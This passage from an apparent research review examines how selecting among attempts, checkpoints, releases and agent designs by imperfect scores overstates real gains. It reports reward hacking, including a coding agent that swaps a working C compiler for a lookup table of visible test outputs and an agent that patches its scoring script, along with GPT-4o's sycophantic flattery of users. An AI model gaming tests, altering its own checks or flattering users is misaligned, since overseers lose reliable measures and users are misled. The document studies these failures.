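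Tests can also give different results on the same patch. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, found such unreliable tests in 11.3% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite, a set of software bugs. Two of the problems involved Python sets, which have no fixed order, so a patch that didn't sort the results passed on some runs and failed on others. Resampling makes this worse because it gives a faulty patch more chances to pass. If the patch passes by luck one time in ten, an agent that submits the same fault 20 times has an 88% chance of getting it accepted.

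That paper's best-known result is that DeepSeek-Coder-V2 produced a passing patch for 15.9% of SWE-bench Lite problems with one attempt and 56% with 250. The official tests decided which attempts passed, so the 56% depends on having the benchmark's own tests as the verifier. A developer with a new bug would have to find the right patch without those tests.

Collecting more verdicts from language-model judges does not always help. Iyengar analysed the verdicts of eight judge models on answers to MATH-500 problems. A randomly chosen judge accepted 93.1% of correct answers and 50.7% of wrong ones. Taking the majority of nine judge calls raised these rates to 95.5% and 53.4%, which left the average ceiling unchanged. The judges tended to make the same mistakes. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, nine calls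 reduced false acceptances by a quarter and raised success by 4.8 percentage points with 64 candidates. By the odds formula, extra judging raises the ceiling only if it lowers f/τ, so a developer needs to measure both rates.

### Submitting the highest-scoring attempt

If the proxy score is the share of tests passed, submitting the highest-scoring attempt has nearly the same ceiling as resampling. With enough attempts, some will pass every test, and the chooser must pick among them without further information. The two rules differ when no attempt passes every test, because the highest-scoring rule still submits one. In the example with a 68% ceiling, fewer than 1% of rejected attempts are correct, so submitting one would almost always be a mistake.

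With a more detailed score than accept or reject, success at large N depends on how often the top-ranked attempts are correct, instead of the average among all accepted attempts. The top-ranked attempts can be correct more or less often than that average. On MATH-500, Iyengar found that picking the answer with the highest combined score from many verifiers gave 86% to 93% correct answers, compared with about 81% when judges accepted or rejected answers. On GPQA, the same combined score gave about 43%, compared with 46% to 49% from a single judge call per candidate.

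Iyengar also examined 22 attempts by one agent at each of 492 SWE-bench Verified problems. A language model read each patch, without running it, and estimated the probability that it was correct. With only one attempt, requiring a probability of at least 0.5 reduced the share of solved problems from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the rule discarded correct patches when there was no other attempt to submit. Having no cutoff worked best with one attempt, a lenient cutoff with two, and a stricter one with four or more. With two or more attempts, submitting the highest-scoring patch beat every fixed cutoff. With 16, it solved 4.4 percentage points more of the problems than the best of the three cutoffs.

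This seems to conflict with a theoretical result in *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025), that resampling is more accurate than best-of-n for the same amount of computation. *ROC-n-reroll* also shows that, under either rule, accuracy on each task depends on the shape of the verifier's ROC curve, which plots true acceptances against false ones as the cutoff changes. Different conditions probably explain the conflict. Resampling can stop early on easy tasks and spend longer on hard ones, whereas Iyengar gave every problem the same number of attempts and the same cutoff, and counted an empty submission as a failure.

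The top of the ranking also matters for forecasting. When Iyengar used six attempts per problem to predict the success of the best of 16, the forecast was 2.4 points too high. Replacing the observed distribution of scores with a normal one made the forecast 7.4 points too low.

The table compares a random pick, the verifier's pick and a perfect choice from the same attempts, to show how much of the possible improvement selection achieves on real patches. The first two rows come from the experiment with 16 attempts by Qwen3-32B, in which Raghavendra and colleagues also ranked patches by an agent-written checklist. The third comes from *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), which took one attempt each from Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5 and used Gemini 2.5 Flash to choose among them.

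| Verifier | Random pick | Verifier's pick | Perfect choice | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-written tests, 16 attempts | 22.6% | 33.6% | 51.4% | 38% |
| Agent-written checklist, 16 attempts | 22.6% | 40.6% | 51.4% | 63% |
| Judge model, 3 attempts | 76.1% | 78.2% | 84.4% | 25% |

All three verifiers did better than chance but fell well short of the best possible selection. The experiments used different agents and numbers of attempts, so the last column cannot be used to rank the verifiers across experiments. On the same patches, however, the checklist clearly beat the tests. Neither experiment shows selection making results worse, but both used few attempts and scored patches after the agents had finished.

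### Visible and hidden tests on large programs

On longer projects, agents usually see the tests and revise their code until it passes. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) contains 30 such projects, from a small parser for the JSON data format to an operating system kernel. Each has a written specification, visible tests that check features one at a time and hidden tests that combine them. For a database, one visible test might check that it can join two tables and another that it can group rows, while a hidden test requires both in a single query. The specification requires every such combination, so a complete program should pass both sets of tests.

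Nearly every agent scored high on the visible tests, but scores on the hidden tests varied widely. The gap between visible and hidden scores grew with project size. The largest gap was 21 percentage points on projects under 10,000 lines of code and 100 points on projects over 25,000 lines. Size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

The experiment compared three ways of organizing the search:

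- Linear search revises one program repeatedly and returns the last version.
- Autoresearch also revises a single program but keeps the version with the best visible score so far.
- AIDE, developed partly by the same researchers, explores a tree of versions and tends to extend the highest-scoring one.

Linear had a large gap without selecting a final version by score, so much of the gap must arise while the agent is writing code to pass tests it can see. If keeping the best visible score were the main cause, Linear should have had the smallest gap, but the results were mixed. With Claude Code, the gap was 43 to 48 points under all three methods. With Codex, the gap was largest under Autoresearch, and AIDE had the best hidden score. With OpenCode, AIDE had the largest gap, and the other two methods had better hidden scores.

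In SpecBench, the search method also determines which program the agent revises next, so changing the selection rule changes the attempts too. The experiment therefore doesn't isolate the effect of selection. A cleaner design would save one set of attempts and apply different selection rules to it, as *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* does for patches.

One run does show selection picking the worse of two existing programs. The task was to write a compiler for the programming language C. Codex first wrote a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later it ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line lookup table. This version passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Codex invented the exploit, but AIDE, which selected by visible score,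 chose the lookup table over the partly working compiler.

Longer searches did not close the gap. Under AIDE and Linear, the typical gap grew in the later steps, while under Autoresearch it stayed flatter. The worst gaps persisted throughout and often grew. In an earlier study that Zhao and colleagues include as an appendix, agents optimized small programs for graphics chips, using a tree search that selected by measured speed. The share of tasks with a speed-up in isolation exceeded the share with a speed-up in a full training workload by 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps and by 57.8 points after 100. The additional search produced improvements that didn't carry over to the full workload, though the agent and the selection again both contributed.

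Zhao and colleagues call the gap between visible and hidden scores a measure of reward hacking. The lookup table is clearly reward hacking, but they found that deliberate exploits were rare. A more common failure was a program whose features worked separately but not together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because the code for grouping rows could not find columns that came from a joined table. An agent trying to build a complete database could easily have made the same mistake.

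The SpecBench paper's comparison with another C compiler supports this reading. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that compiler under human supervision, without using SpecBench's tests. It still passed 97.8% of the visible tests but only 83.3% of the hidden ones, mainly because it accepted invalid programs that a C compiler should reject. The paper treats this 14.5-point gap as reward hacking against the different test suite that guided the compiler's development, though incomplete work seems a simpler description.

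Adding more visible tests also had mixed effects. With tests that combined features, the gap on the SQL database task fell from 35 points to 9, which suggests that the agent could do the work once the tests required it. The gap grew by 25 points on the C compiler task and hardly changed on several others. The gap is therefore best read as the amount by which visible tests overstate a program's quality. This is the number that matters when choosing between programs, because selection by visible score favours both unfinished work and deliberate cheating.

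### Robot actions, task progress and safety

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) isolates selection much better, because the model that proposes actions never changes and the researchers control the verifier's errors. The study tested π0.5, a model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. In a simulator, the robot had to complete 60 tasks while following safety rules, such as not touching a person's hand. Every five control steps, the model proposed up to 75 short sequences of actions. The verifier simulated each sequence, scored its safety and task progress with equal weight, and chose the one with the highest total.

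The team compared a perfect verifier with three faulty ones. One misjudged object positions by around 10 centimetres, and the other two simulated an arm that responded too weakly or too strongly. Each condition had 600 trials.

| Verifier | Candidates (n) | Task completed safely | Safety rule broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| Perfect | 75 | 49.8% | 4.5% |
| Wrong object positions | 75 | 44.5% | 9.8% |
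| Arm too weak | 75 | 48.7% | 7.8% |
| Arm too strong | 75 | 47.8% | 9.5% |

On average, selection with a faulty verifier was no worse than no selection, but it lost much of the benefit of a perfect verifier, and more on safety than on task completion. A perfect verifier cut safety violations by more than half, while the three faulty ones, taken together, reduced them only from 10.3% to 9.1%.

Results on some groups of tasks got worse as candidates were added. On the hardest tasks near people, with the arm simulated as too strong, safe completion fell from 82% with 30 candidates to 70% with 75, and violations rose from 10% to 18%. Khattar and colleagues acknowledge that they chose these groups after seeing the results, and each percentage comes from only 50 trials. When they increased the repetitions per task from 10 to 18, safe completion still fell, from 77% to 64%. The verifier's predicted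 score for this group also fell between 30 and 75 candidates, so the decline is not a simple case of the proxy score rising while true quality falls.

In one banana-placing task, the robot finished every time, but the share of trials with violations rose from 40% with 5 candidates to 80% with 50. Each setting had only ten trials, so the size of the change is very uncertain. An outcome metric that recorded only whether the banana reached its place would have shown no change.

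Khattar and colleagues tested whether filtering out actions that look dangerous would help, using saved decisions from 40 of the tasks and the verifier with wrong object positions. They discarded every action with a predicted violation and chose the one with the most predicted task progress from the rest. The chosen action was in fact unsafe in 95 decisions with 5 candidates and in 161 with 75. With more candidates, it was more likely that at least one unsafe action would look both safe and productive, and the filter could not remove such actions because it relied on the same faulty predictions.

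Soft selection recovered a few percentage points of safe completion when the arm's response was wrong, but did little when object positions were wrong. The team also fitted new weights for safety and task progress by maximizing the true combined score on saved decisions. With wrong object positions, the fitted weight for predicted safety was zero. The new weights raised safe completion from 45.5% to 47.7%, but also raised violations from 8.5% to 9.2%.

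## Choosing one checkpoint or release by its results

A team usually keeps the checkpoint that scores highest on a selection set. Companies choose which finished candidate to release in much the same way, often with an extra test on real users.

The highest-scoring checkpoint or release may not be the best one, either because it was lucky on the tasks in the selection set or because the score rewards the wrong thing. A larger set makes luck less likely, but it doesn't correct a flawed score and only makes it more precise.

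### Luck on a finite selection set

Suppose a training run produces 20 checkpoints whose true accuracies average 50%, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. The team scores each checkpoint on a separate random sample of 200 tasks. The standard error of each score is √(0.5 × 0.5/200), or about 3.5 points, so the scores vary much more from chance than from real differences in accuracy.

Quality and chance together give the scores a standard deviation of about 3.7 points. The best of 20 normal draws lies 1.87 standard deviations above average, so the winner scores about 6.9 points above the average checkpoint. By the shrinkage formula, only 7.4% of that lead, or 0.5 points, reflects better quality. The checkpoint with the highest quality would have been 1.9 points above average.

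| Tasks per checkpoint | Standard error, in points | Winner's measured lead | Winner's true lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3.5 | 6.9 | 0.5 |
| 800 | 1.8 | 3.8 | 0.9 |
| 2,000 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| 20,000 | 0.35 | 2.0 | 1.8 |

Teams usually score all checkpoints on the same tasks, which makes the errors correlated. An unusually easy set of tasks then raises every score without changing the ranking. Only the tasks that some checkpoints solve and others fail can affect the choice. Two unrelated models with 50% accuracy would get different results on half the tasks, but checkpoints from one run behave more alike. If each pair differs on 10% of the tasks, their errors have a correlation of 0.8. With 200 shared tasks, the winner's measured lead falls to 3.5 points and its true lead rises to 1.0. Luck still accounts for 2.5 points of the measured lead, down from 6.4.

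### How much of the gain survives on new questions

Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, studied checkpoints from 75 runs of supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers. Most runs were on mathematics and the rest on commonsense questions, with models of 1.7 billion to 14 billion parameters. Each run produced 10 to 31 checkpoints. In the median run, the most accurate checkpoint scored 3.5 points higher than the least accurate, so there seems to be plenty to gain from choosing well.

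They split the test questions at random into two halves, picked the most accurate checkpoint on one half, and compared it with the run's final checkpoint on both. They repeated this for 200 splits per run, using each half in turn for selection. The chosen checkpoint beat the final one by 1.33 points on the half used for selection, but by only 0.05 points on the other half (95% confidence interval −0.22 to +0.34). Selection therefore inflated the apparent gain by about 1.29 points, which was nearly all of it.

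The study detected little or no gain from searching for a checkpoint better than the last one. This does not mean that all the checkpoints were equally good. Later checkpoints have had more training, so the final one is probably harder to beat than the average checkpoint in the worked example.

In 60 of the mathematics runs, the team chose checkpoints on separate validation questions and measured them on the test questions. Raising the number of validation questions from 32 to just over 300 improved the chosen checkpoint by an average of 0.32 points. The chosen checkpoint averaged 0.31 points worse than the final one with 32 questions and 0.01 points better with the full set, though neither difference from the final checkpoint is clearly different from zero. Choosing by accuracy on the full set beat the final checkpoint in 9 of 19 training configurations and lost to it in the other 10.

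The team then repeated the experiment on 12 new commonsense runs, with the procedure fixed before training began. Choosing a checkpoint with 1,024 questions instead of 32 improved the result by 0.87 points, but the lead over the final checkpoint was 0.09 points, again too small to confirm. For small fine-tuning runs like these, keeping the last checkpoint looks like a reasonable default.

The same experiments include a mild case of selecting by the wrong metric. Many teams choose the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, which is higher when the model assigns lower probability to the reference answers. In the mathematics runs, that checkpoint was 0.70 points less accurate than the final one, and using about ten times as many validation questions improved the result by only 0.05 points. In the commonsense runs, more validation data may have helped somewhat, but the lowest-loss checkpoint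 was still 0.96 points less accurate than the final one. A model can assign lower probability to the reference wording and still get more answers right, so measuring loss precisely may not identify the most accurate checkpoint.

### Choosing with the training reward

*PragReST* used the original model, before any of this training, as the judge for both training and selection. The researchers saved a checkpoint after every training step and scored each on up to 600 newly generated questions, 100 for each of six kinds of implied meaning. They removed any question that had appeared in training and chose the later checkpoint when scores tied.

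Two of the researchers checked the judge on 100 answers. It agreed with them on 80, and of the answers it accepted, they considered 22% wrong. With 600 questions, the standard error from chance is only about 1.6 points for a model that gets 80% right. Using 60,000 questions would cut that to 0.16 points but would not reduce the judge's error rate.

Despite those mistakes, the chosen checkpoints were on average 5.4 to 5.5 points more accurate than the original models on three outside benchmarks with their own answer keys. The judge was evidently good enough for training and selection to improve the models, although a more accurate judge might have picked a better checkpoint.

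### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

The best-documented case of a wrong metric in a commercial release is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the sycophancy got through the company's review.

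OpenAI ran a candidate for release on fixed sets of questions (offline evaluations), tested its safety, had experts talk to it at length, and finally gave it to a small share of users in an A/B test, which compares how different groups of users respond to different versions of a product. The offline evaluations generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the model, but some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. None of the evaluations that OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy, so the company had to weigh a few people's impressions against positive numbers, and it released the model based on the numbers.

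Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, describe how OpenAI chose which version of the update to release. Their New York Times investigation drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers had made many versions, and OpenAI ran A/B tests on the handful that scored highest for intelligence and safety. According to four employees, users preferred the answers of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to prolong conversations and to validate the user. OpenAI released it anyway on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later.

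A bigger A/B test would not have prevented this, because users in the test did like HH and a larger sample would have confirmed it.

Training also contributed to the fault. The update included a new training signal that rewarded the model for answers like those users had given a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial separately, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a simpler explanation, that training had given too much weight to conversations users liked. In both accounts, training made the model sycophantic, and the selection process failed to reject it.

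Selection may also have increased the sycophancy, because the A/B test and the new training signal both measured users' approval. If the finalists differed in how much they flattered people, the test would have tended to favor the more flattering ones. Neither OpenAI nor the reporters have described how sycophantic the rejected finalists were, so it is impossible to tell whether HH was more sycophantic than a random pick would have been.

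OpenAI made a similar trade-off in the rollback. It went back to GG, a version from late March, to keep that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. But GG was one of "the last couple of" updates that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had described as too sycophantic.

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its review and to treat problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. A candidate that fails on these grounds cannot make up for it with better coding, as it could if sycophancy were just one part of an overall score. The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that the company is now willing to reject a more capable model for such problems.

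### A/B tests and user retention

One worry about A/B tests is that developers will often choose a release by retention, the rate at which users come back. Retention is easier to measure than whether an answer helped, and it directly affects revenue. A more useful model should improve retention, but so might a model that avoids disagreeing with people, keeps offering to continue the conversation, or hides its ignorance so that users don't try a competitor.

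Some evidence suggests that retention influences such decisions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure at OpenAI by April 2025, and that HH did well on it. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), published that August, says the company cares more about whether people get what they came for than about how long they stay. It also says the company watches whether they return, because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful. In October, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the newer, safer version was not connecting with users, and circulated a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

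OpenAI's reasoning about returning users is sensible for most tasks, since few people keep using a tool that fails them, but it is weaker for conversation. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for a month, and the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may do harm, or unhappy people may talk to a chatbot more. In either case, frequent use is a poor sign that the product is helping someone. Some users also stayed attached to GPT-4o long after the April update. When OpenAI announced that it would retire the model in February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported protests from users who found its replacement cold, although only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still chose GPT-4o each day.

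There is still little evidence that A/B tests make models worse. Most of it comes from one release, in which retention was one of several measures and training had also changed. Choosing between two versions can at most double the chance of any habit, so a single test is weak selection, although a company that runs many tests in succession applies more selection pressure. Isolating the effect of retention would require comparing versions that are equally good at users' tasks and differ mainly in how agreeable they are, and no company has published such a test.

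### Private testing for a leaderboard

Public rankings give companies another reason to test many versions of a model. On Chatbot Arena, later called LMArena and now Arena, users see two anonymous answers to their question and vote for the better one. A statistical model converts the votes into a score for each AI model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* found that companies could enter several unreleased variants under false names, learn their scores privately and publish only the best. Meta had 27 variants on the main leaderboard in the run-up to Llama 4's release, and 16 more on the image leaderboard. Google had 10. Several of the paper's researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

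The identical copies that the researchers entered scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. The margins of error overlap in both pairs, as LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out for the identical copies, but a company can still publish the higher score.

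The size of the benefit depends on the number of votes, because more votes make each score more accurate. The identical copies had margins of about 21 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 11 points if these are 95% intervals. Keeping the better of two identical copies would then add 6 points on average, and keeping the best of 27 would add about 21. LMArena puts the advantage at around 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes. These figures are compatible, because a margin of 21 points corresponds to only about 1,000 votes between evenly matched models. With 3,000 votes, the same calculation gives the best of 50 equal variants an advantage of about 14 points by chance.

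*The Leaderboard Illusion* also includes a simulation that shows larger effects but is less informative. In the main text, testing 20 variants raises the best score by about 50 points, while in a summary in the same paper, testing 10 raises it by about 100. LMArena objects that the result depends on how much the researchers assumed the variants differ, and they did not base that assumption on the leaderboard's data.

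LMArena's main argument is that luck disappears after release, because new users keep voting on the published model and its score moves towards its true level. These votes correct the score, just as measuring a winning checkpoint on a held-out set would, but they cannot undo the choice of variant or the publicity from a high rank at launch. A leader's margin can also be tiny. According to The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*, researchers at MIT and IBM changed which model ranked first by removing 2 of 57,477 votes. They searched for the most influential votes, which chance would rarely single out, but the two leading models must have been almost level.

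Besides a choice of variants, private tests can give a company prompts to train on. When the researchers who criticized the leaderboard increased their own entries from one variant to three, the share of its prompts they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. Part of any later gain may therefore come from training on the kind of question that the leaderboard's users ask.

The operators have since changed some of their rules. LMArena's September policy (2025) marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until the model has collected enough votes after release, but still allows companies to test multiple variants. The version in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) also requires companies to confirm in writing that a model listed on the leaderboard shortly before its public release is identical to the released model.

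Llama 4 shows why such a rule was needed. The version that reached second place in April 2025 was not the one Meta released to the public. According to Tweakers' *Meta gebruikte aparte versie van Llama 4 om hoog te scoren*, LMArena described it as aimed at producing answers that people prefer, and Meta acknowledged that it was a separate version. Fresh votes would not have exposed a problem with that version if voters kept preferring its answers. Under the new rule, the public should at least get the model that people voted for, but a company can still pick that model from dozens of variants because its style wins votes.

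## Repeated selection among agent designs

Developers who improve an agent design select repeatedly, starting each round from the design chosen in the last one, whereas a team that picks a checkpoint usually selects only once. Developers have long written the changes by hand, but now a language model often writes them too.

In a typical loop, a model called the *proposer* reads the current design, or *incumbent*, and some record of its failures, then writes one or more changed versions. A program runs each version on the selection set. If the best version scores higher than the incumbent, it becomes the incumbent for the next round. Accepting any version with a higher score is called *greedy acceptance*. The model's weights stay fixed throughout, but after dozens of rounds the agent may search, remember and check its work quite differently.

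### What repetition adds to a single choice

Repeated selection can reach designs that a single choice would almost never find. Suppose a loop runs for 20 rounds, each choosing among the current design and four new proposals. A loop that chose at random among these five options would make the same 20 choices with probability 1/5^20, so selection can apply up to 20·log 5, or about 32 nats, of optimization. Choosing once among the original design and 80 proposals written from it applies at most log 81, or about 4.4 nats. Repeated selection can also keep a useful change from round 3 while later rounds add to it.

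Errors can build up in the same way. Hu and Tang analyse a loop in which every proposal is equally harmful, so any apparent improvement is luck. The table assumes that each proposal makes the agent 2 points worse, four proposals compete in each round, every round uses fresh tasks, and the errors in the four comparisons are independent and normally distributed.

| Standard error of each comparison | Chance that a round accepts a change | Expected change in quality after 20 rounds |
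|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 82% | −33 points |
| 2.5 points | 61% | −25 points |
| 1.25 points | 20% | −8 points |
| 0.6 points | 0.3% | −0.1 points |

This loop accepts only changes with a measured gain, so its log would show steady progress even if the agent were getting worse. Halving the standard error takes four times as many tasks.

Most loops in practice reuse one selection set, so an incumbent that won partly by luck keeps its inflated score in later rounds. Challengers have to beat that score, which slows the decline but can also block a real improvement. Hu and Tang call this possible effect lock-in. In their experiments with 16 tasks, selection scores overstated the gain from changes accepted over an already selected incumbent by 5.2 points on average, compared with the 9.7 points their model implies for fresh tasks. This difference is consistent with lock-in but does not prove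 it, because later versions may also inherit some of the incumbent's luck.

Reuse causes another problem if the proposer can see past scores. Suppose 100 answer sheets for a test of 100 yes-or-no questions are filled in by coin flips. The best sheet will score about 62%. Somebody who knows all 100 scores can do better by reversing every answer on the sheets that scored below 50% and then answering each question by majority vote. The combined sheet will score about 79% on this test, but it would still get 50% on new questions. The extra 17 points come from the scores of sheets that simple selection would have discarded. A language model that reads past scores may well repeat features of versions that scored high by luck, though it will not carry out this exact procedure.

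Statisticians study this problem as adaptive data analysis. Hu and Tang cite two 2015 papers, *The reusable holdout* by Dwork and colleagues and *The Ladder* by Blum and Hardt, for limits on how much overfitting can result from reusing a held-out set. These limits address how much chance can inflate the reused score, but not whether the score measures the right thing.

### Measured progress on a reused selection set

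Hu and Tang measured how far a loop's own score differs from its real progress. They used Qwen models, and in most runs the same model solved the tasks and rewrote its instructions. Each run began with a one-sentence instruction such as "Classify the question." In each round, the model doing the rewriting received the current instruction and four failures, then wrote four new versions of up to 120 words each. The tasks were sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77) and school-level mathematics (GSM8K). Hu and Tang used another 600 tasks of each kind only to measure true accuracy.

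The first rewrite often helped because the starting instruction was bare. After that, only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the current instruction, depending on the model and task. On average, later rewrites lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 13.5 points.

Hu and Tang fixed the design and hypotheses of their main study before running it. They compared selection sets of 16, 64 and 256 tasks, with eight runs for each combination of model, task and set size. The failures shown to the proposer came from a separate pool, so the size of the selection set affected only the scoring. The final instruction's score exceeded its held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points with 16 tasks and by 1 to 5 points with 256. In the Banking77 runs with 16 tasks, the measured score rose by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy fell by 0.6 points.

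On TREC, enlarging the selection set from 16 tasks to 256 raised the smaller model's real gain from 13.7 to 24.2 points and the larger model's from 14.0 to 20.4. A larger set did not always produce a better instruction, and on GSM8K there was little to gain with any size.

They also tested two widely available prompt optimizers. One of them, GEPA, rewrites an instruction after analyzing failures and returns the version with the best validation score. The table shows what could be inferred from that score with 16 validation tasks, after 1,000 task evaluations.

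| Task | Gain implied by the validation score | Gain on held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|
| TREC | 38.8 points | 19.2 points |
| Banking77 | 18.8 points | 1.2 points |
| GSM8K | 6.2 points | −0.9 points |

With 256 validation tasks, the two gains differed by at most 3 points, but GEPA's real improvement was no larger than with the small set. Scoring each version on 256 tasks uses up the budget quickly, so after 2,250 evaluations GEPA had collected 9 programs with the large set and 91 with the small one. The small set was a misleading measure of progress, but the extra search it allowed seems to have made up for the noisier selection.

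The other optimizer, MIPROv2, writes a fixed collection of instructions and then searches among them, which is closer to a single choice. With 16 tasks, its validation scores overstated the gain by up to 7 points, compared with up to 26 for GEPA. The two systems differ in other ways, so repeated selection may not explain the whole gap. On TREC, MIPROv2 did benefit from the larger set, gaining 11.4 points instead of 5.8.

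In the main study, none of the rules that required stronger evidence before accepting a change beat greedy acceptance over whole runs. One rule was a significance test at the 5% level. With 16 tasks, a new version that lost no tasks had to win at least five to pass, a measured gain of 31 points, and a version that lost any tasks needed a larger gain. On TREC, this rule gave up 7.4 points of real improvement with the smaller model and 12.3 with the larger one. Averaged over all models and tasks, a rule that discounted each measured gain using data from earlier pilot runs ended 2.1 points below greedy acceptance, and a rule that chose on half of the tasks and confirmed on the other half ended 1.6 points below it. Both differences could be due to chance. Strict rules prevent some bad changes but also reject good ones, and greedy acceptance may already be fairly strict because a new version has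 to beat an incumbent whose own score was helped by luck.

### Checking the gain on fresh tasks

A better remedy is to leave the loop unchanged and measure its result separately. Hu and Tang scored the starting and final instructions on 64 tasks not used in selection. This took 128 evaluations, a tenth as many as the loop had used with 16 tasks. The separate scoring removed the average bias from the reported gain and reduced the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7.

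An error of 5.7 points is still as large as many of the gains. If two instructions give different results on a fifth of the tasks, the standard error of their difference over n tasks is about √(0.2/n), which is 5.6 points for 64 tasks and 2 points for 500. A 64-task check can therefore show that a 20-point gain is false, but it is too small to confirm a real gain of 3 points. These experiments changed only instructions. Agents that act over many steps give more variable results, so they probably need checks with more tasks.

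*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a fuller check called SIREN. After the search ends, SIREN freezes a shortlist of candidates and repeatedly splits a separate pool of tasks in two. For each split, it uses one part to weight the candidates by their scores and the other to measure the weighted result, then averages over the splits. This gives the developer an estimate, with a confidence interval, of how well the whole procedure of choosing from that shortlist performs. The estimate does not account for how the shortlist might have differed if the search had run again.

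Keeping the check separate also allows a search with fewer evaluations. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should the Evaluation Budget Go in LLM-Driven Agent Scaffold Evolution?*, scored the first ten agent designs in each run on all 300 search tasks and later ones on only 60. After the search, they tested the leading designs on more tasks, repeatedly dropping the weaker half. In most settings, this produced a better final design than scoring every candidate on every task, with about half as many evaluations. It helped that most of the 60 tasks were the same for every design. In a replay of earlier searches, scoring closely matched designs on the same tasks ranked them correctly 73% of the time, compared with 67% when each design had a different selection of equally informative tasks. Search without feedback did much worse, so some selection during the loop was useful.

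### A loop that kept its scores from the agent

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that repeated selection can find general improvements. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues work at Weco AI, which developed AIDE, the tree-search agent in the SpecBench experiments. Their system, AIDE², rewrites the code of an agent that does AI research tasks, such as training a model to reach a target, or improving a heuristic algorithm or another agent's prompts.

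AIDE² uses two levels of selection. On each task, an inner agent improves a program using a public score until it has used up a fixed budget. It then submits one program, which AIDE² scores on private data. The agent's grade is its average private score over all tasks. An outer agent reads the code and grades of earlier versions of the inner agent and proposes a rewrite of the best one so far. AIDE² keeps the rewrite only if its grade is higher.

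Hiding the private score changes what selection favours. If one version of the agent fits its programs closely to the public score and another writes programs that work just as well on new data, the public score might rank the first higher, but the private score will rank the second higher. The agent under revision never sees the private score, so it cannot tune its programs to it. This protection is weaker in the outer loop, where the proposer sees the grades and every rewrite reuses the same private data. The private data is therefore a selection set, and only an outside test can show how much of the rise in grade reflects real improvement.

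The main run lasted eight days and produced 99 proposals, of which AIDE² accepted seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for an agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. In two further runs, AIDE² accepted two and four proposals.

The team then tested agents from the main run on four benchmarks not used for selection: programming contests, machine-learning competitions, research codebases and a weather-forecasting model. The final agent matched or beat the human-engineered one on all four. The weather result is especially useful because no selection task resembled it. But the incumbent from step 47 did better than the final agent on the weather and machine-learning benchmarks, so the last two accepted changes did not help on every benchmark.

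Reward hacking also fell, although AIDE² never selected against it directly. The team tested for it with GPU code, as in the SpecBench appendix, by checking whether speed-ups measured in isolation also appeared in full training. By this measure, the starting agent hacked the score in 55% of 38 cases, the step-47 agent in 39% and the final agent in 32%. The human-engineered agent's rate was also 39%.

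The private grade is a plausible explanation for the fall, because it penalizes programs that do well only on the score the agent can see, and the chip test checks for a similar fault. The final agent's prompts also remind the model that private data will decide the score and that it should prefer robust solutions. Srikanth and colleagues did not establish which changes caused the fall. The numbers are also small. The fall from 55% to 32% is a drop from 21 cases to 12, and the cases are not fully independent because the team tried the same chip code in several training programs. As with SpecBench, some of the cases may be honest work that failed to carry over.

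It can be hard to tell whether a change improved the agent or only its score. In one task, the private scoring script crashed on every test case whenever a single one failed, and the final agent's code included an accepted patch that prevented this. Srikanth and colleagues present the patch as a repair of a broken evaluation, which seems fair. But such a patch can raise the grade without improving the agent's research, and a less legitimate change to the scoring could have passed the same selection rule.

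The evidence for AIDE² also comes mainly from one run, conducted by the company that makes both the system and the agent it was compared with. In the two further runs, the loop again found changes that were accepted, but the outside tests covered only agents from the main run. The team also used the step-47 agent as the proposer to test whether an improved agent was better at improving agents. Over three runs each, it reached an average grade of 0.780 and the human-engineered proposer reached 0.782, a difference too small to show that either was better.

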